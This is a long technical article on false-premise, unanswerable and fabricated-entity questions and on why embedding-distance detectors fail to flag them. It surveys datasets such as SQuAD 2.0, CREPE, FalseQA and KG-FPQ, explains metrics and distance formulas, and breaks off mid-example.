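# False-premise and unanswerable questions that resemble ordinary ones

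## What these questions are and why familiarity is a poor guide to them

A question-answering system is a program that takes a question in everyday language and returns an answer, either from a passage supplied with the question or from what it learned in training. Most such systems now run on a language model, a neural network trained to predict text. Some questions have no correct answer as asked. Gibberish is an easy case, but the harder cases have ordinary grammar and an ordinary subject, and many differ by one word from a question that has a good answer.

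One kind of unanswerable question depends on the passage it is asked about. For example, a text about the Endangered Species Act, the American wildlife law, mentions "a 1937 treaty prohibiting the hunting of right and gray whales" and, just after it, the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940. A reader can learn from this text what the 1937 treaty prohibited but not what it was called, because the text never names it. *Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) gives the question about the treaty's name as an example of an unanswerable question, along with a wrong answer that a careless system might give, "Bald Eagle Protection Act". The question might be answerable from a different passage, but with this one the right response is to abstain, which means declining to give a definite answer.

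A false-premise question rests on an untrue assumption. "When did Marie Curie discover uranium?" has no answer, because Martin Klaproth identified uranium in 1789, decades before she was born. It resembles "When did Marie Curie discover radium?", which has an answer, 1898. *Which Linguist Invented the Lightbulb?* (Kim, Pavlick and colleagues, 2021) uses the uranium question as an example and points out that answering with any year endorses the mistake. The right response is premise correction, which here means saying that Klaproth discovered uranium, not Curie. A bare "I don't know" is better than a date, but it leaves the asker believing that there is a date to find.

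Finally, a question can name a thing that does not exist. The Scheldt runs through the Belgian town of Oudenaarde. "Oudervelde" is an invented name on the same Flemish pattern, so asking which river runs through Oudervelde is a fabricated-entity query. The right response is to say that the town is unknown, rather than that there is no such town, because no system has records of every hamlet and the name could turn out to belong to a real but tiny place.

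The categories overlap. Linguists call an assumption that speakers take for granted a presupposition. Kim and colleagues follow the philosopher P. F. Strawson in holding that a phrase such as "the current monarch of France" presupposes that there is one, though linguists still argue over this. On that view, a fabricated-entity query is a false-premise question whose false premise is that the thing exists. It still deserves its own name because the system has no correct fact to replace the error with, and because catching the error takes different knowledge. A system needs facts about Curie to catch the error in the uranium question, but for the Oudervelde question it needs some way to distinguish names it has encountered from names it has not.

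Hu, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Won't Get Fooled Again*, offer a more formal test for a false premise. They write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, and a question as a triple with a part missing. In "How many eyes does the sun have?", the missing part is the quantity, and the thing to count is itself a triple (sun, has, eyes). That inner triple is false, so the question has a false premise. "Does the sun have eyes?" has no false premise, because the asker does not assume the triple and "no" is a complete answer.

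Researchers define "abstention" differently. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) counts any response that refrains from answering directly, including one that points out what is wrong with the question. The grading instructions in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) do the same. Under this rule, "I'm not sure" and "Klaproth discovered uranium, not Curie" get the same score, although only the second helps the person who asked. When comparing methods, it helps to keep abstention and premise correction separate.

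### Why distance looks like a good alarm

A language model represents each text internally as an embedding, a list of numbers that can be hundreds or thousands long. Texts with similar wording and subject usually have similar lists. If each list had only two numbers, every question would be a point on a map. Questions about chemists might be near (2, 3) and questions about Belgian rivers near (8, 1), while a fragment of computer code might be far away at (40, −25).

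An input is in-distribution if it comes from the same kind of data as a reference set, such as the questions on which developers trained the system, and out-of-distribution if it comes from a different kind. The boundary is fuzzy. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that only the training examples themselves are indisputably in-distribution. Arora, Huang and He (2021), in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, distinguish two kinds of shift in text. A background shift is a change in domain or style, as when a system trained on film reviews receives book reviews. A semantic shift is a change in the content that determines the right output, as when a flight-booking assistant receives a request for meal vouchers.

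A distance-based detector computes the embedding of a new input, measures how far it lies from the reference set, and flags the input if the distance exceeds a threshold. The system can then abstain or hand the question to a person. A model learns from examples, so it should do better on inputs that resemble them. As Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020) stress in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, users do stray from the training data, and errors become more likely when they do. Distance from the examples should therefore help predict errors.

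Familiarity is a poor guide because a question can acquire a false premise with little change in its subject or style. Replacing "radium" with "uranium" in the Curie question keeps the length, grammar and tone the same, and both are radioactive metals that appear together in any account of her work. On the imaginary map, the point might move from (2.0, 3.0) to (2.1, 3.0). The premise becomes false because Curie discovered radium but not uranium, which is a fact about the history of chemistry and doesn't affect the style of the sentence. The problem with the treaty question lies in its relation to a passage whose vocabulary it shares, so closeness to the passage would, if anything, count in its favour. An invented Flemish town has a name much like those of real towns that seldom appear in print.

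A stricter threshold does not fix the detector. To catch the uranium question at (2.1, 3.0), it would have to flag every question at least as far out, including sound ones about obscure chemists at, say, (2.6, 3.4).

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, make a more general version of the objection, mainly about image classifiers. They argue that the distance between an input's features and the training features is a poor test even of whether the input comes from a different distribution. A network trained only to tell cats from dogs need not learn the features that distinguish an airplane, so it may confidently classify an airplane as a cat or a dog. They also note that a distance combines many dimensions, most of them irrelevant to the difference at issue, so it can hide a difference that is present in the features. This matters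 for false premises because an embedding may still contain useful information when a distance measure fails.

Some researchers describe these questions as out-of-distribution. Arora and colleagues list unanswerable questions as a case of semantic shift. Hu and colleagues hold that false premises rarely appear in natural text, so questions built on them fall outside what models saw in training. This is plausible for a question about the eyes of the sun, which may well lie at some distance from ordinary ones. It is less convincing for mistakes people make in earnest. One of the Google search queries that Kim and colleagues examined was for the stock symbol of Mars candy, but Mars is not publicly traded. In any case, "out-of-distribution" describes where a question came from, and the detector has access only to the point the question maps to.

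People make a similar mistake. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, they usually answer "two", even when they know that the Ark was Noah's. Psychologists call this the Moses illusion. *Moses, money, and multiple-choice* (Speckmann and Unkelbach, 2020) discusses one explanation, partial matching, in which readers compare only parts of the sentence with what they remember and accept a near fit, which is also enough to pass a distance threshold.

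### Unusual, wrong, or not to be answered

Much of the confusion about detectors comes from treating three questions as one: whether the input is unusual, whether this model's answer will be wrong, and whether anyone should answer the question as asked.

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, treated unusual inputs and wrong answers as two related problems. Guérin and colleagues distinguish the two more sharply. They define a model's scope as the set of inputs on which its output is correct, $D_f = \{x : f(x) = \Omega(x)\}$, where $f(x)$ is the model's output for the input $x$ and $\Omega(x)$ is the correct output. They argue that a safety monitor should reject any input outside that scope, whether or not it looks familiar. Different models trained on the same data will have different scopes. Dario, Chenevier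 and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, apply the distinction to software that finds the runway during an aircraft's landing, and repeat the warning that unfamiliarity is at best a rough proxy for error.

Kamath and colleagues distinguish unanswerable questions from those a model would probably get wrong. If a passage does not contain the answer, no person or system could infer it from that passage. But when a model abstains because it would probably make a mistake, another model might still answer correctly.

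Consider an assistant whose developers trained it on plainly worded questions about the history of science.

| Question | Reply | Unusual input? | Wrong reply? | Defective question? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When did Marie Curie discover radium? | 1898 | No | No | No |
| The same, in mock-Elizabethan verse | 1898 | Yes | No | No |
| When did Marie Curie win her second Nobel Prize? | 1903 | No | Yes (it was 1911) | No |
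| When did Marie Curie discover uranium? | 1896 | No | Yes | Yes |
| When did Marie Curie discover uranium? | She did not; Klaproth identified it in 1789 | No | No | Yes |

A perfect distance-based detector would flag only the verse, which the assistant handled well. A perfect error detector would flag the reply about the Nobel Prize and the reply "1896". A perfect detector of defective questions would flag the uranium question both times, including the time the assistant handled it correctly. The remedies differ too. More training could fix the Nobel date, but it cannot produce a true date for Curie's discovery of uranium, because she did not discover it.

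### How to score a detector

Suppose a system receives 100 questions, of which 80 are sound and 20 are bad, where "bad" covers all three kinds from the start of the section. The system answers 56 of the sound questions correctly, answers 8 wrongly, and turns away 16. It answers 6 of the bad questions as if they were sound and turns away the other 14, some by abstaining and some by correcting the premise.

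Coverage is the share of questions that the system answers, which is 70% (56 + 8 + 6 out of 100). The abstention rate is the other 30%, if a premise correction counts as abstaining. Over-rejection is the share of sound questions that the system refuses or disputes, which is 16 out of 80, or 20%. The system also catches 14 of the 20 bad questions, or 70%, but this figure means little without the over-rejection rate, because a system that rejected every question would catch all 20.

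Even the catch rate has more than one definition. Kirichenko and colleagues measure "abstention recall" over the questions labeled as calling for abstention, which in the example gives 14 out of 20, or 70%. *Know Your Limits*, a survey of the field by Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), gives a formula under the same name that also includes the 8 sound but wrongly answered questions in the denominator, presumably because a model should abstain where it is about to err. That gives 14 out of 28, or 50%. The two figures differ only because the second formula counts questions that this model happens to get wrong along with questions that nobody should answer.

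Many detectors produce a score instead of a verdict, and for these researchers usually report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen bad question scores as more suspect than a randomly chosen sound one. Suppose two bad questions score 9 and 5, and five sound ones score 7, 6, 4, 3 and 1. The 9 is higher than all five sound scores and the 5 is higher than three of them, so the bad question scores higher in 8 of the 10 possible pairs, and the AUROC is 0.8. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.0. A value below 0.5 means that the bad questions tend to score as less suspect than the sound ones.

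AUROC does not set the threshold for rejecting questions, and in this example it is 0.8 whichever threshold is used. If the system rejects every question that scores above 8, it catches one of the two bad questions and rejects no sound ones. If it rejects every question above 4.5, it catches both bad questions but also rejects two of the five sound ones, an over-rejection rate of 40%.

The meaning of an AUROC score also depends on which two groups the detector had to separate. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) describes AUROC as a measure of how well uncertainty scores separate in-distribution from out-of-distribution inputs. In the survey by Wen and colleagues, it measures how well the scores identify correct predictions. A detector could score 0.95 on either task and still do no better than chance at separating the uranium question from the radium question.

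AUROC also doesn't reflect how rare bad questions are. Suppose the system from the first example receives 1,000 questions, of which only 10 are bad, and its rates stay the same. It declines or disputes 7 of the bad questions and 198 of the 990 sound ones. This means 198 of the 205 questions it declines or disputes are reasonable.

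## How the questions are built to resemble answerable ones

Researchers test detectors on collections of sound and bad questions, and the results depend heavily on how the bad ones were made. If the bad questions use different words from the sound ones, a detector can score well from the wording alone. Rajpurkar and colleagues ran into this problem when they looked for data to test whether reading systems abstain when they should. In one earlier collection, 65% of the unanswerable questions came with a passage that contained no plausible answer. If a question asks for a company and the passage mentions none, a system can reject the question without understanding it.

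"Know What You Don't Know: Unanswerable Questions for SQuAD" sets two requirements for unanswerable questions. Each question must be relevant to its passage, so that counting the words they share does not reveal that it is unanswerable. The passage must also contain a "plausible answer", meaning something of the type the question asks for. For the question "What was the name of the 1937 treaty?", the plausible answer is "Bald Eagle Protection Act", because it is the name of a legal measure and appears in the passage.

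### Writing questions against a passage

In the original Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD), every question is answered by a phrase in a Wikipedia paragraph. SQuAD 2.0 adds 53,775 unanswerable questions about the same paragraphs, written by crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online. Each worker saw a whole article and wrote up to five questions per paragraph that could not be answered from that paragraph alone. Each question had to refer to something in the paragraph, and the paragraph had to contain a plausible but wrong answer. The workers also saw the existing answerable questions, which encouraged them to write in the same style. Rajpurkar and colleagues discarded the work of anyone who wrote 25 or fewer questions on an article, because people who misunderstood the task tended to quit early.

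They then read 100 unanswerable questions, chosen at random from the development set (the part researchers use for tuning), and sorted them by how each one departs from the passage.

| Kind | What the passage states | Question | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | Several hospital pharmacies outsource risky preparations | "What types of pharmacy functions have never been outsourced?" | 9% |
| Antonym | The dinosaurs' extinction let the rainforest spread | "The extinction of what led to the decline of rainforests?" | 20% |
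| Entity swap | The projection in the Third Assessment Report | "What was the projection of sea level increases in the fourth assessment report?" | 21% |
| Mutual exclusion | BSkyB, a broadcaster, waived a charge for some subscribers | "What service did BSkyB give away for free unconditionally?" | 15% |
| Impossible condition | Union forces left Jacksonville, fought, and came back | "After what battle did Union forces leave Jacksonville for good?" | 4% |
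| Other | A variant of *Y. pestis* caused the Black Death | "Who discovered Y. pestis?" | 24% |
| Answerable after all | | | 7% |

Davis (2021), in *Unanswerable Questions about Images and Texts*, argues that every kind in this table except the last is a form of invalid premise. This fits the rainforest question, which assumes a decline that the passage contradicts, but it fits others less well. Alexandre Yersin discovered *Y. pestis* in 1894, so the question about its discovery assumes nothing false, and the passage merely omits the answer. The fourth assessment report also exists. SQuAD 2.0 therefore mixes questions whose premises need correcting with questions that a system should simply decline to answer, and its labels do not distinguish them.

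The 7% in the last row is the labelling error. Since the sample had only 100 questions, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 14%. If 7% of the questions labelled unanswerable are really sound, even a flawless detector would have an AUROC of about 0.965 instead of 1.0, because it would rank those questions no higher than the other sound ones.

Rajpurkar and colleagues tested how hard the new questions were by training three reading systems and scoring them by F1, which gives partial credit when an answer shares words with the correct one. On an unanswerable question, abstaining gets full marks and any answer gets zero. The best system, DocQA with ELMo word representations, scored 85.8% on the original SQuAD but 66.3% on SQuAD 2.0, even though its SQuAD 2.0 training included unanswerable questions and it could abstain. Human workers scored 89.5% on SQuAD 2.0, and a program that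 always abstained would score 48.9%. When the systems answered an unanswerable question, about half of their answers exactly matched the plausible answer that the crowdworker had marked, as did about half of people's mistaken answers.

Automatic methods produced much easier questions. An earlier procedure by Jia and Liang changed answerable questions by rule, swapping a name or number for a similar one or a word for its antonym. When Rajpurkar and colleagues trained and tested the same DocQA system on data with these questions, it scored 89.6%, compared with 67.6% on the SQuAD 2.0 development set. Edits made by rule follow a few patterns, which a system can learn.

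#### How far apart the pairs are

The crowdworkers did not have to start from a particular answerable question, so SQuAD 2.0 has no official matched pairs. In *Learning to Ask Unanswerable Questions for Machine Reading Comprehension*, Zhu, Dong and colleagues (2019) paired some answerable and unanswerable questions that pointed to the same phrase in the same paragraph. In a paragraph about schools in the Australian state of Victoria, "Victoria Department of Education" is the correct answer to "What organization runs the public schools in Victoria?" and the plausible answer to the unanswerable question "What organization runs the waste management in Victoria?"

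Zhu, Dong and colleagues found 20,240 such pairs, with an average Levenshtein distance of 3.5. Levenshtein distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into another. The researchers do not state whether they counted words or letters, but their examples only make sense if they counted words. Replacing "public schools" with "waste management" takes two word substitutions but about sixteen single-letter changes. If they did count words, the typical pair differs by three or four words, which is more than the one word separating the uranium question from the radium question but still a small part of most questions.

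The average of 3.5 makes the dataset's unanswerable questions look closer to answerable ones than they are overall. Where several questions pointed to the same phrase, Zhu, Dong and colleagues kept only the closest pair. The test set is hidden from outside researchers, so they worked with the 49,443 unanswerable questions in the other two parts, and about 60% of those ended up without a partner. The unpaired questions may well resemble answerable ones in subject and style, but the average doesn't include them.

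Zhu, Dong and colleagues wanted the pairs as examples for a program that turns answerable questions into unanswerable ones. Three raters judged 65% of the program's questions to be unanswerable, compared with 95% of those that people had written. One simpler version of the program dropped "in Victoria" from a question about which church runs some private schools there, and the question still had an answer. A baseline that fetched a similar question from a different article produced unanswerable questions 96% of the time, but the raters scored their relevance to the original question and passage at only 1.52 out of 3, compared with 2.95 for the program's edits and 2.96 for the human ones. Only the human writers produced questions that were both close to the originals and reliably unanswerable.

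#### A pattern that remains

By 2023, language models had overtaken the human score on SQuAD 2.0, but they may not have learned to check whether a passage supports an answer. In *The Impacts of Unanswerable Questions on the Robustness of Machine Reading Comprehension*, Tran, Do and colleagues (2023) suspected that models trained on the dataset look for the one sentence that shares the most words with the question and use only that sentence to decide whether to abstain.

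In one test, researchers added a misleading sentence to passages that contained the answer. One question asked which choice is typically left independent when a writer wants to keep a discussion abstract. The answer, "encoding", was in the passage. The added sentence repeated the question's wording but stated that the "base64 choice" is typically left "not independent", which has no bearing on the right answer. Yet the F1 score of BERT, a widely used language model, fell from 84.8% to 24.2%, and two related models did about as badly. Most often, the models switched from a correct answer to declaring the question unanswerable, which happened for 38% to 45% of the questions, depending on the model.

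The likely cause is how crowdworkers wrote the questions. Many took a sentence from the paragraph and wrote a question that contradicts it, so a near-match with a contradiction became a reliable sign that no answer exists. A model can therefore score well on SQuAD 2.0 by relying on this pattern, which would lead it to reject too many answerable questions elsewhere.

### Replacing the passage, and questions nobody planned

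Another way to make a question unanswerable is to keep its wording and remove the passage that answers it. Before SQuAD 2.0, Clark and Gardner paired SQuAD questions with other paragraphs from the same article, choosing ones that shared vocabulary with the question. Later experiments on models' hidden states use similar curated sets based on Natural Questions, a collection of Google search queries, and MuSiQue, a collection of questions that need several steps of reasoning.

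Pairing a question with a replacement passage lets the same question appear as both answerable and unanswerable, so a classifier that reads only the question cannot tell the two cases apart. However, Rajpurkar and colleagues found that the replacement paragraphs in Clark and Gardner's pairings were often not very relevant to the question. The DocQA system scored 83.0% on SQuAD with these questions added, about 15 points above its score on SQuAD 2.0. The replacement may also not contain a plausible answer, or it may contain the real answer in other words, which makes the "unanswerable" label wrong.

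Davis describes a more careful method, which Mahendru and colleagues developed for questions about pictures. It first extracts the question's premise. "Why is the ground wet?", for example, assumes that the ground is wet. It then searches for a picture that looks much like the original but shows dry ground. An earlier method paired questions with random pictures, so most questions had nothing to do with their pictures. A text version of Mahendru's method would need a passage that matches the original except for the one fact on which the question depends.

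Some questions are unanswerable although nobody designed them that way. For NewsQA, a dataset about news articles, crowdworkers wrote questions after seeing only a summary, so they couldn't know what the full article contained. Only 9.5% of the questions were counted as unanswerable, and Rajpurkar and colleagues found that some of these did have an answer in the article and that others asked for something outside the task, such as a summary. VizWiz collects photographs and spoken questions from blind people who wanted help with what was in front of them. According to Davis, 28% of its questions are unanswerable, often because the photograph is poor.

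People who type such questions into a search engine have not seen the page it will return, so they cannot borrow its wording and contradict one detail, as SQuAD 2.0's crowdworkers could with the paragraph in view. Tran and colleagues, citing 2021 work by Asai and Choi, note that unanswerable queries in Natural Questions and in TyDi QA, a multilingual dataset, remained difficult for models that had surpassed people on SQuAD 2.0. This fits the suspicion that the models had learned the crowdworkers' habits, though the datasets also differ in other ways, such as document length.

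### False premises from people who believed them

CREPE is a set of 8,400 questions from the Reddit forum ELI5 ("Explain Like I'm Five"), where people ask for simple explanations. About a quarter contain a false presupposition. One asks, "How exactly is current stored in power plants?" The asker wants to know the mechanism and has not considered that power plants do not store current. Annotators marked the false presuppositions and wrote corrections, so CREPE can test premise correction as well as abstention. Its official test set has 3,004 questions, of which 751 have a false presupposition.

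Sound and unsound questions come from the same forum and from consecutive periods. Their writers had the same purpose, and none tried to write a trick question. This shared origin removes most of the accidental differences that appear when one group writes the unsound questions and another supplies the sound ones.

It also makes the labels harder to get right. Hu and colleagues point out that judging whether a premise in CREPE is false can take expert knowledge or context. Wagner (2026) tested several detectors on CREPE in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* and notes that the dataset's annotations are inherently somewhat ambiguous, but gives no error rate. In the power-plant question, for example, a generous reader could take "current" loosely and give a useful answer, because a pumped-storage plant does hold energy in reserve.

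Shafiei, Saffari and Moosavi (2025) add in *MultiHoax* that CREPE is mostly about science and technology, which limits what it can show about history or sport. They also discuss (QA)², a smaller set of 602 questions from the internet, whose labels can become outdated. "When is Steven Universe Season 5 coming to Hulu?" has a false premise only while Hulu has no plan to carry the season. A model with newer information than the annotators had could answer correctly and still be marked wrong.

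### False premises made by editing

Hu and colleagues decided against collecting false premises from real text. False premises are rare there, so finding them takes a lot of work, and the ones that turn up have already fooled a person. The researchers wanted errors that any adult would notice, to test whether models use knowledge they already have.

FalseQA is a dataset of 2,365 false-premise questions. It began with 29 questions that researchers wrote and sorted by type of error. Twenty annotators then wrote more, using a list of words for inspiration. In the most common type, at 23%, the question attributes a property to something that lacks it ("How long has the Sun been transparent?"). Others involve an impossible action ("How far can a fish walk on the street?"), an event that never happened ("When did Zuckerberg start Google?") or a rank beyond the end of a list ("What is the 50th largest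 province in China?").

Each annotator then edited the false question into a sound one, with as few changes as possible, and explained the error in writing. This produced 2,365 matched pairs. For example, "List a software that is developed by Edison" became "List a software that is developed by Bill Gates". The false questions average 10.6 words and punctuation marks and the sound ones 10.4, so a question's length doesn't indicate whether it is false.

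Some edits were larger. Turning "What was the place where the tennis match was launched in the 1200s?" into a question about where the French Open took place in 2021 takes five word edits. Because the false-premise question came first, the valid one keeps its phrasing, and few people would ask for "the place where the French Open was held" when they could ask where it was. The two kinds of question are more like each other than like what people type into a search box.

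A larger limitation is that the premises are absurd. "Fish" and "walk" seldom appear together in ordinary text, so a model could pick out the fish question from that unlikely combination without checking any fact about fish. The uranium question has no such clue. Shafiei and colleagues report that recent models handle FalseQA's questions easily, and Hu and colleagues had already noticed that ChatGPT did so in its first months.

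#### Swapping facts in a knowledge graph

A knowledge graph stores facts as triples, such as (John Lennon, place of death, New York City). In *KG-FPQ*, Zhu, Xiao and colleagues (2024) took 14,860 true triples about art, people and places from part of Wikidata, a public knowledge graph, and made six false versions of each by replacing the last element. Language models then turned each false triple into one yes-or-no question and one open question, for a total of about 178,000 questions. For example, replacing New York City with Liverpool gives "Did John Lennon die in Liverpool?" and "Where in Liverpool did John Lennon die?"

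An early trial on 1,000 triples produced some odd questions, such as "Is John Lennon languages spoken English?" Another asked whether Czechoslovakia is present in the work *Czechoslovakia*, because the original character shares a name with the work he appears in and the replacement changed both. Zhu, Xiao and colleagues filtered out the triples that caused such problems and reviewed the full dataset by hand.

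The six substitutes differ in how closely they are related to the original fact. This depends partly on how many links, or hops, separate the substitute from the subject. Liverpool is one hop from Lennon because the graph links them directly through another relation. It also depends on whether the substitute is the same kind of thing as the true answer. Liverpool is a city, like New York City, but the *Mona Lisa* is a painting, so even someone who knows little about Lennon can doubt that he died in it.

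Zhu, Xiao and colleagues asked the model to confirm the true triple before asking about the false one, and they dropped the item if it answered no. A model that accepted the false claim that Lennon died in Liverpool had just confirmed that he died in New York. The table gives average accuracy on the questions about art. Ten models answered the yes-or-no questions, but only eight of them also answered the open ones, so the two columns are not strictly comparable.

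| Substitute | Yes-or-no | Open |
|---|---|---|
| Within five hops of the subject, same kind as the true answer | 70% | 48% |
| Within five hops, different kind | 83% | 48% |
| Not within five hops, same kind | 78% | 53% |
| Not within five hops, different kind | 88% | 55% |
| Not within five hops, has the same relation as the true answer | 74% | 49% |
| Not within five hops, has a different relation | 87% | 55% |

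When the substitute was the same kind of thing as the true answer, accuracy on yes-or-no questions was 8 points lower if the substitute was near the subject. Within the five-hop range, most models became more accurate as the number of hops grew. This pattern was weaker for open questions. Another language model marked those answers and agreed with human judges 93% of the time, so small differences in the open-question scores may mean little.

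These results matter for distance-based detectors because the false premises that misled models most often were those closest to the truth. Hops in a knowledge graph and distances between embeddings are different measures, but if they roughly agree, a distance threshold would flag the *Mona Lisa* premise and miss the Liverpool one.

The yes-or-no scores call for some caution because "no" is always the correct reply to a false premise in this test. Llama2-13B-Chat was among the most accurate models on false premises, but it also rejected well over half of the true ones, so its score partly reflects a tendency to say no. Dropping the items on which it rejected the true fact only partly fixes this problem.

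#### Hiding the error behind another step

In the datasets so far, a single fact is usually enough to show that the premise is false. *MultiHoax* contains 700 questions that take at least two steps. In one, the reader has to name the Iranian wrestler who won the 125 kg freestyle gold at the first Olympics where Zahra Nemati carried her country's flag. To spot the false premise, the reader must work out that these were the 2016 Games in Rio and then find that no Iranian won that event. Hassan Yazdani won Iran's only freestyle gold there, in the 74 kg class. Each question comes with three tempting wrong answers, here including Yazdani, and a fourth option, "I do not know", which is the only one counted as correct.

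Shafiei and colleagues collected Wikipedia pages on ten subjects in seven countries. A language model extracted facts from each page and drafted questions with false premises. An expert reviewer then chose ten questions for each combination of subject and country, revised some, and checked the errors against the pages. Each premise had to be actually false, not just unsupported by the page, which is a stricter requirement than SQuAD 2.0's.

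Daswani and colleagues tried taking sound multi-step questions and swapping a name, such as replacing one American public health doctor with another. After such a swap, it is often unclear whether the premise is false or just impossible to verify. Shafiei and colleagues later chose not to use this method.

One question in *MultiHoax* asks which assassinated US president saw a lot of combat as a volunteer in the Black Hawk War. Abraham Lincoln volunteered in that war but saw no combat. The most helpful reply would name Lincoln and correct the detail, but *MultiHoax* counts "Lincoln" as wrong and "I do not know" as right. Every question also has a false premise, so a model that always chose "I do not know" would get a perfect score, and the dataset cannot measure how often models wrongly reject sound questions.

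### How close the two classes are

A detector may easily separate unanswerable questions from answerable ones even when the edit distance within each pair is small. Suppose someone made a thousand unanswerable questions by inserting "never" into a thousand answerable ones. Every pair would have a Levenshtein distance of one word, yet a program that searched for "never" would separate the two classes almost perfectly.

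Among 100 machine-written questions from the program by Zhu, Dong and colleagues, 54% relied on negation, compared with 32% of the human-written questions in the same analysis. That 32% is well above the 9% that Rajpurkar and colleagues found. The gap may partly reflect different people sorting the questions, but selection probably contributes too, because inserting a negation is a very small edit and a search for the closest pairs will tend to find negations.

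A bag-of-words classifier can test for such giveaways. It records which words a question contains, ignoring their order, and learns a weight for each word from labelled examples. It uses no facts about Curie or power plants, so if it can separate the answerable questions from the others, vocabulary alone is enough to distinguish them.

Wagner ran this test on CREPE and on SelfAware, a widely used benchmark of answerable and unanswerable questions without passages. SelfAware labels questions by whether they have a definite answer at all, not by whether a particular model knows it. Many of the unanswerable ones are philosophical. The two classes come from different sources and cover different subjects, and the bag-of-words classifier separated them with an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.59 on CREPE.

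A detector that scores 0.90 on SelfAware may have learned little more than that philosophical questions use words like "meaning" and "purpose" while trivia questions use names and dates. Such a detector could be useful for spotting philosophical questions, but it would have no basis for flagging "When did Marie Curie discover uranium?", which reads like trivia. A score of 0.75 on CREPE would be more impressive than 0.90 on SelfAware, because vocabulary explains much less of the CREPE score.

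Wagner's 0.59 for CREPE is better read as a minimum for what surface features reveal, though he treats it as an upper limit. His sample had 500 questions of each class, and he kept half for testing, so the classifier had only a few hundred examples to learn from. With more examples, or with phrases as well as single words, it might have found more differences. The gap between 0.59 and SelfAware's 0.87 is still large, and the SelfAware figure came from an even smaller sample of 300.

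Among these datasets, CREPE is the fairest test of false-premise questions that resemble answerable ones, because the same kind of people asked both for the same reasons. Its labels are ambiguous, though, so small differences between detectors are hard to trust. KG-FPQ is also a good test if it is limited to the nearest substitutes, since the false version then differs from the true one only by swapping one name for another of the same kind. FalseQA controls the wording about as well, but not how plausible the false premises are.

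For questions about passages, the closest pairs in SQuAD 2.0 are a strong test of whether a detector notices a small change in the question, provided that it did not learn the crowdworkers' habits from the training set. A detector that reads only the question needs a further check on SQuAD 2.0, because words such as "never" may be more common in one class. Wagner did not run the bag-of-words test on this dataset, and a low edit distance does not replace it. SelfAware instead tests whether a system can recognise kinds of question that have no settled answer.

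## What embedding distance measures and which of these questions it misses

A distance-based detector needs a reference set, usually of questions its developers know to be answerable, and a formula that scores a new question by its distance from that set. The formulas define distance differently, but none needs examples of false-premise or unanswerable questions.

The embedding often comes from a language model's hidden states. The model splits the question into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each layer computes a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every token. Averaging one layer's hidden states over all the tokens gives a single embedding for the question.

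### The formulas

Many detectors compare a new question with the centroid $\mu$, which is the average of the reference embeddings $x_1, \dots, x_n$:

$$\mu = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i$$

Cosine distance depends on the angle between the new embedding $x$ and the centroid:

$$d_{\cos}(x) = 1 - \frac{x \cdot \mu}{\lVert x \rVert \, \lVert \mu \rVert}$$

Here $x \cdot \mu$ is the sum of the products of matching coordinates, and $\lVert x \rVert$ is the length of $x$. The distance is 0 if $x$ and $\mu$ point the same way, 1 if they are at right angles and 2 if they point in opposite directions. Language model embeddings tend to share one dominant direction, which makes the distance small even between unrelated texts, so researchers often subtract an overall average from every embedding before computing it.

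Mahalanobis distance also takes account of how widely the reference questions spread in each direction. It uses their covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how much each coordinate varies and which coordinates vary together:

$$d_M(x) = \sqrt{(x-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (x-\mu)}$$

If the coordinates vary independently, this means dividing each coordinate's deviation from the centroid by its standard deviation, squaring and adding the results, and taking the square root. Suppose the chemistry questions on the earlier imaginary map centre on (2, 3), with a standard deviation of 0.5 horizontally and 0.1 vertically.

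| Question | Position | Cosine distance | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| When did Marie Curie discover uranium? | (2.1, 3.0) | 0.0003 | 0.2 |
| A sound question about an obscure chemist | (2.6, 3.4) | 0.002 | 4.2 |
| A sound question about a Belgian river | (8, 1) | 0.35 | 23.3 |

Both formulas rank the only bad question as the least suspect of the three.

Some texts are unusual by any standard, whether or not they suit the task. Relative Mahalanobis distance tries to allow for this by subtracting the distance $d_0(x)$ to a background set, often general web text, which has its own centroid and covariance matrix:

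$$d_{RM}(x) = d_M(x)^2 - d_0(x)^2$$

*Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models* (Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues, 2025) uses squared distances, as here, while *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026) subtracts the distances without squaring them. Squaring never changes the ranking for plain Mahalanobis distance, but it can for the relative version. Suppose one text is 3 from the reference set and 2 from the background, and another is 10 from the reference set and 9.5 from the background. The first is more suspect without squaring (1 against 0.5), but the second is more suspect with it (9.75 against 5).

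A centroid is a poor summary of a reference set that forms several clusters, because the average of chemistry questions and river questions is close to neither. Nearest-neighbour scores avoid the problem by comparing the new question with individual reference items. If $s_1 \ge s_2 \ge \dots$ are its similarities to those items, from the closest down, the score can be the similarity to the $k$-th closest item or the average over the $k$ closest, with a minus sign so that higher means more suspect:

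$$t_k(x) = -s_k \qquad \text{or} \qquad \bar{t}_k(x) = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} s_j$$

If the radium question is in the reference set, the uranium question has a neighbour only 0.1 away on the map, so a filter based on this score would probably accept it too.

### How a distance can hide a difference

The two-dimensional map places the uranium question close to the radium question by assumption. In a real embedding, distance can fail to separate the two classes of question even when they differ clearly in some direction.

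Suppose an embedding has 100 coordinates. For answerable questions, each coordinate follows a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1), independently of the others. The distribution for unanswerable questions is the same, except that the first coordinate has a mean of 2.

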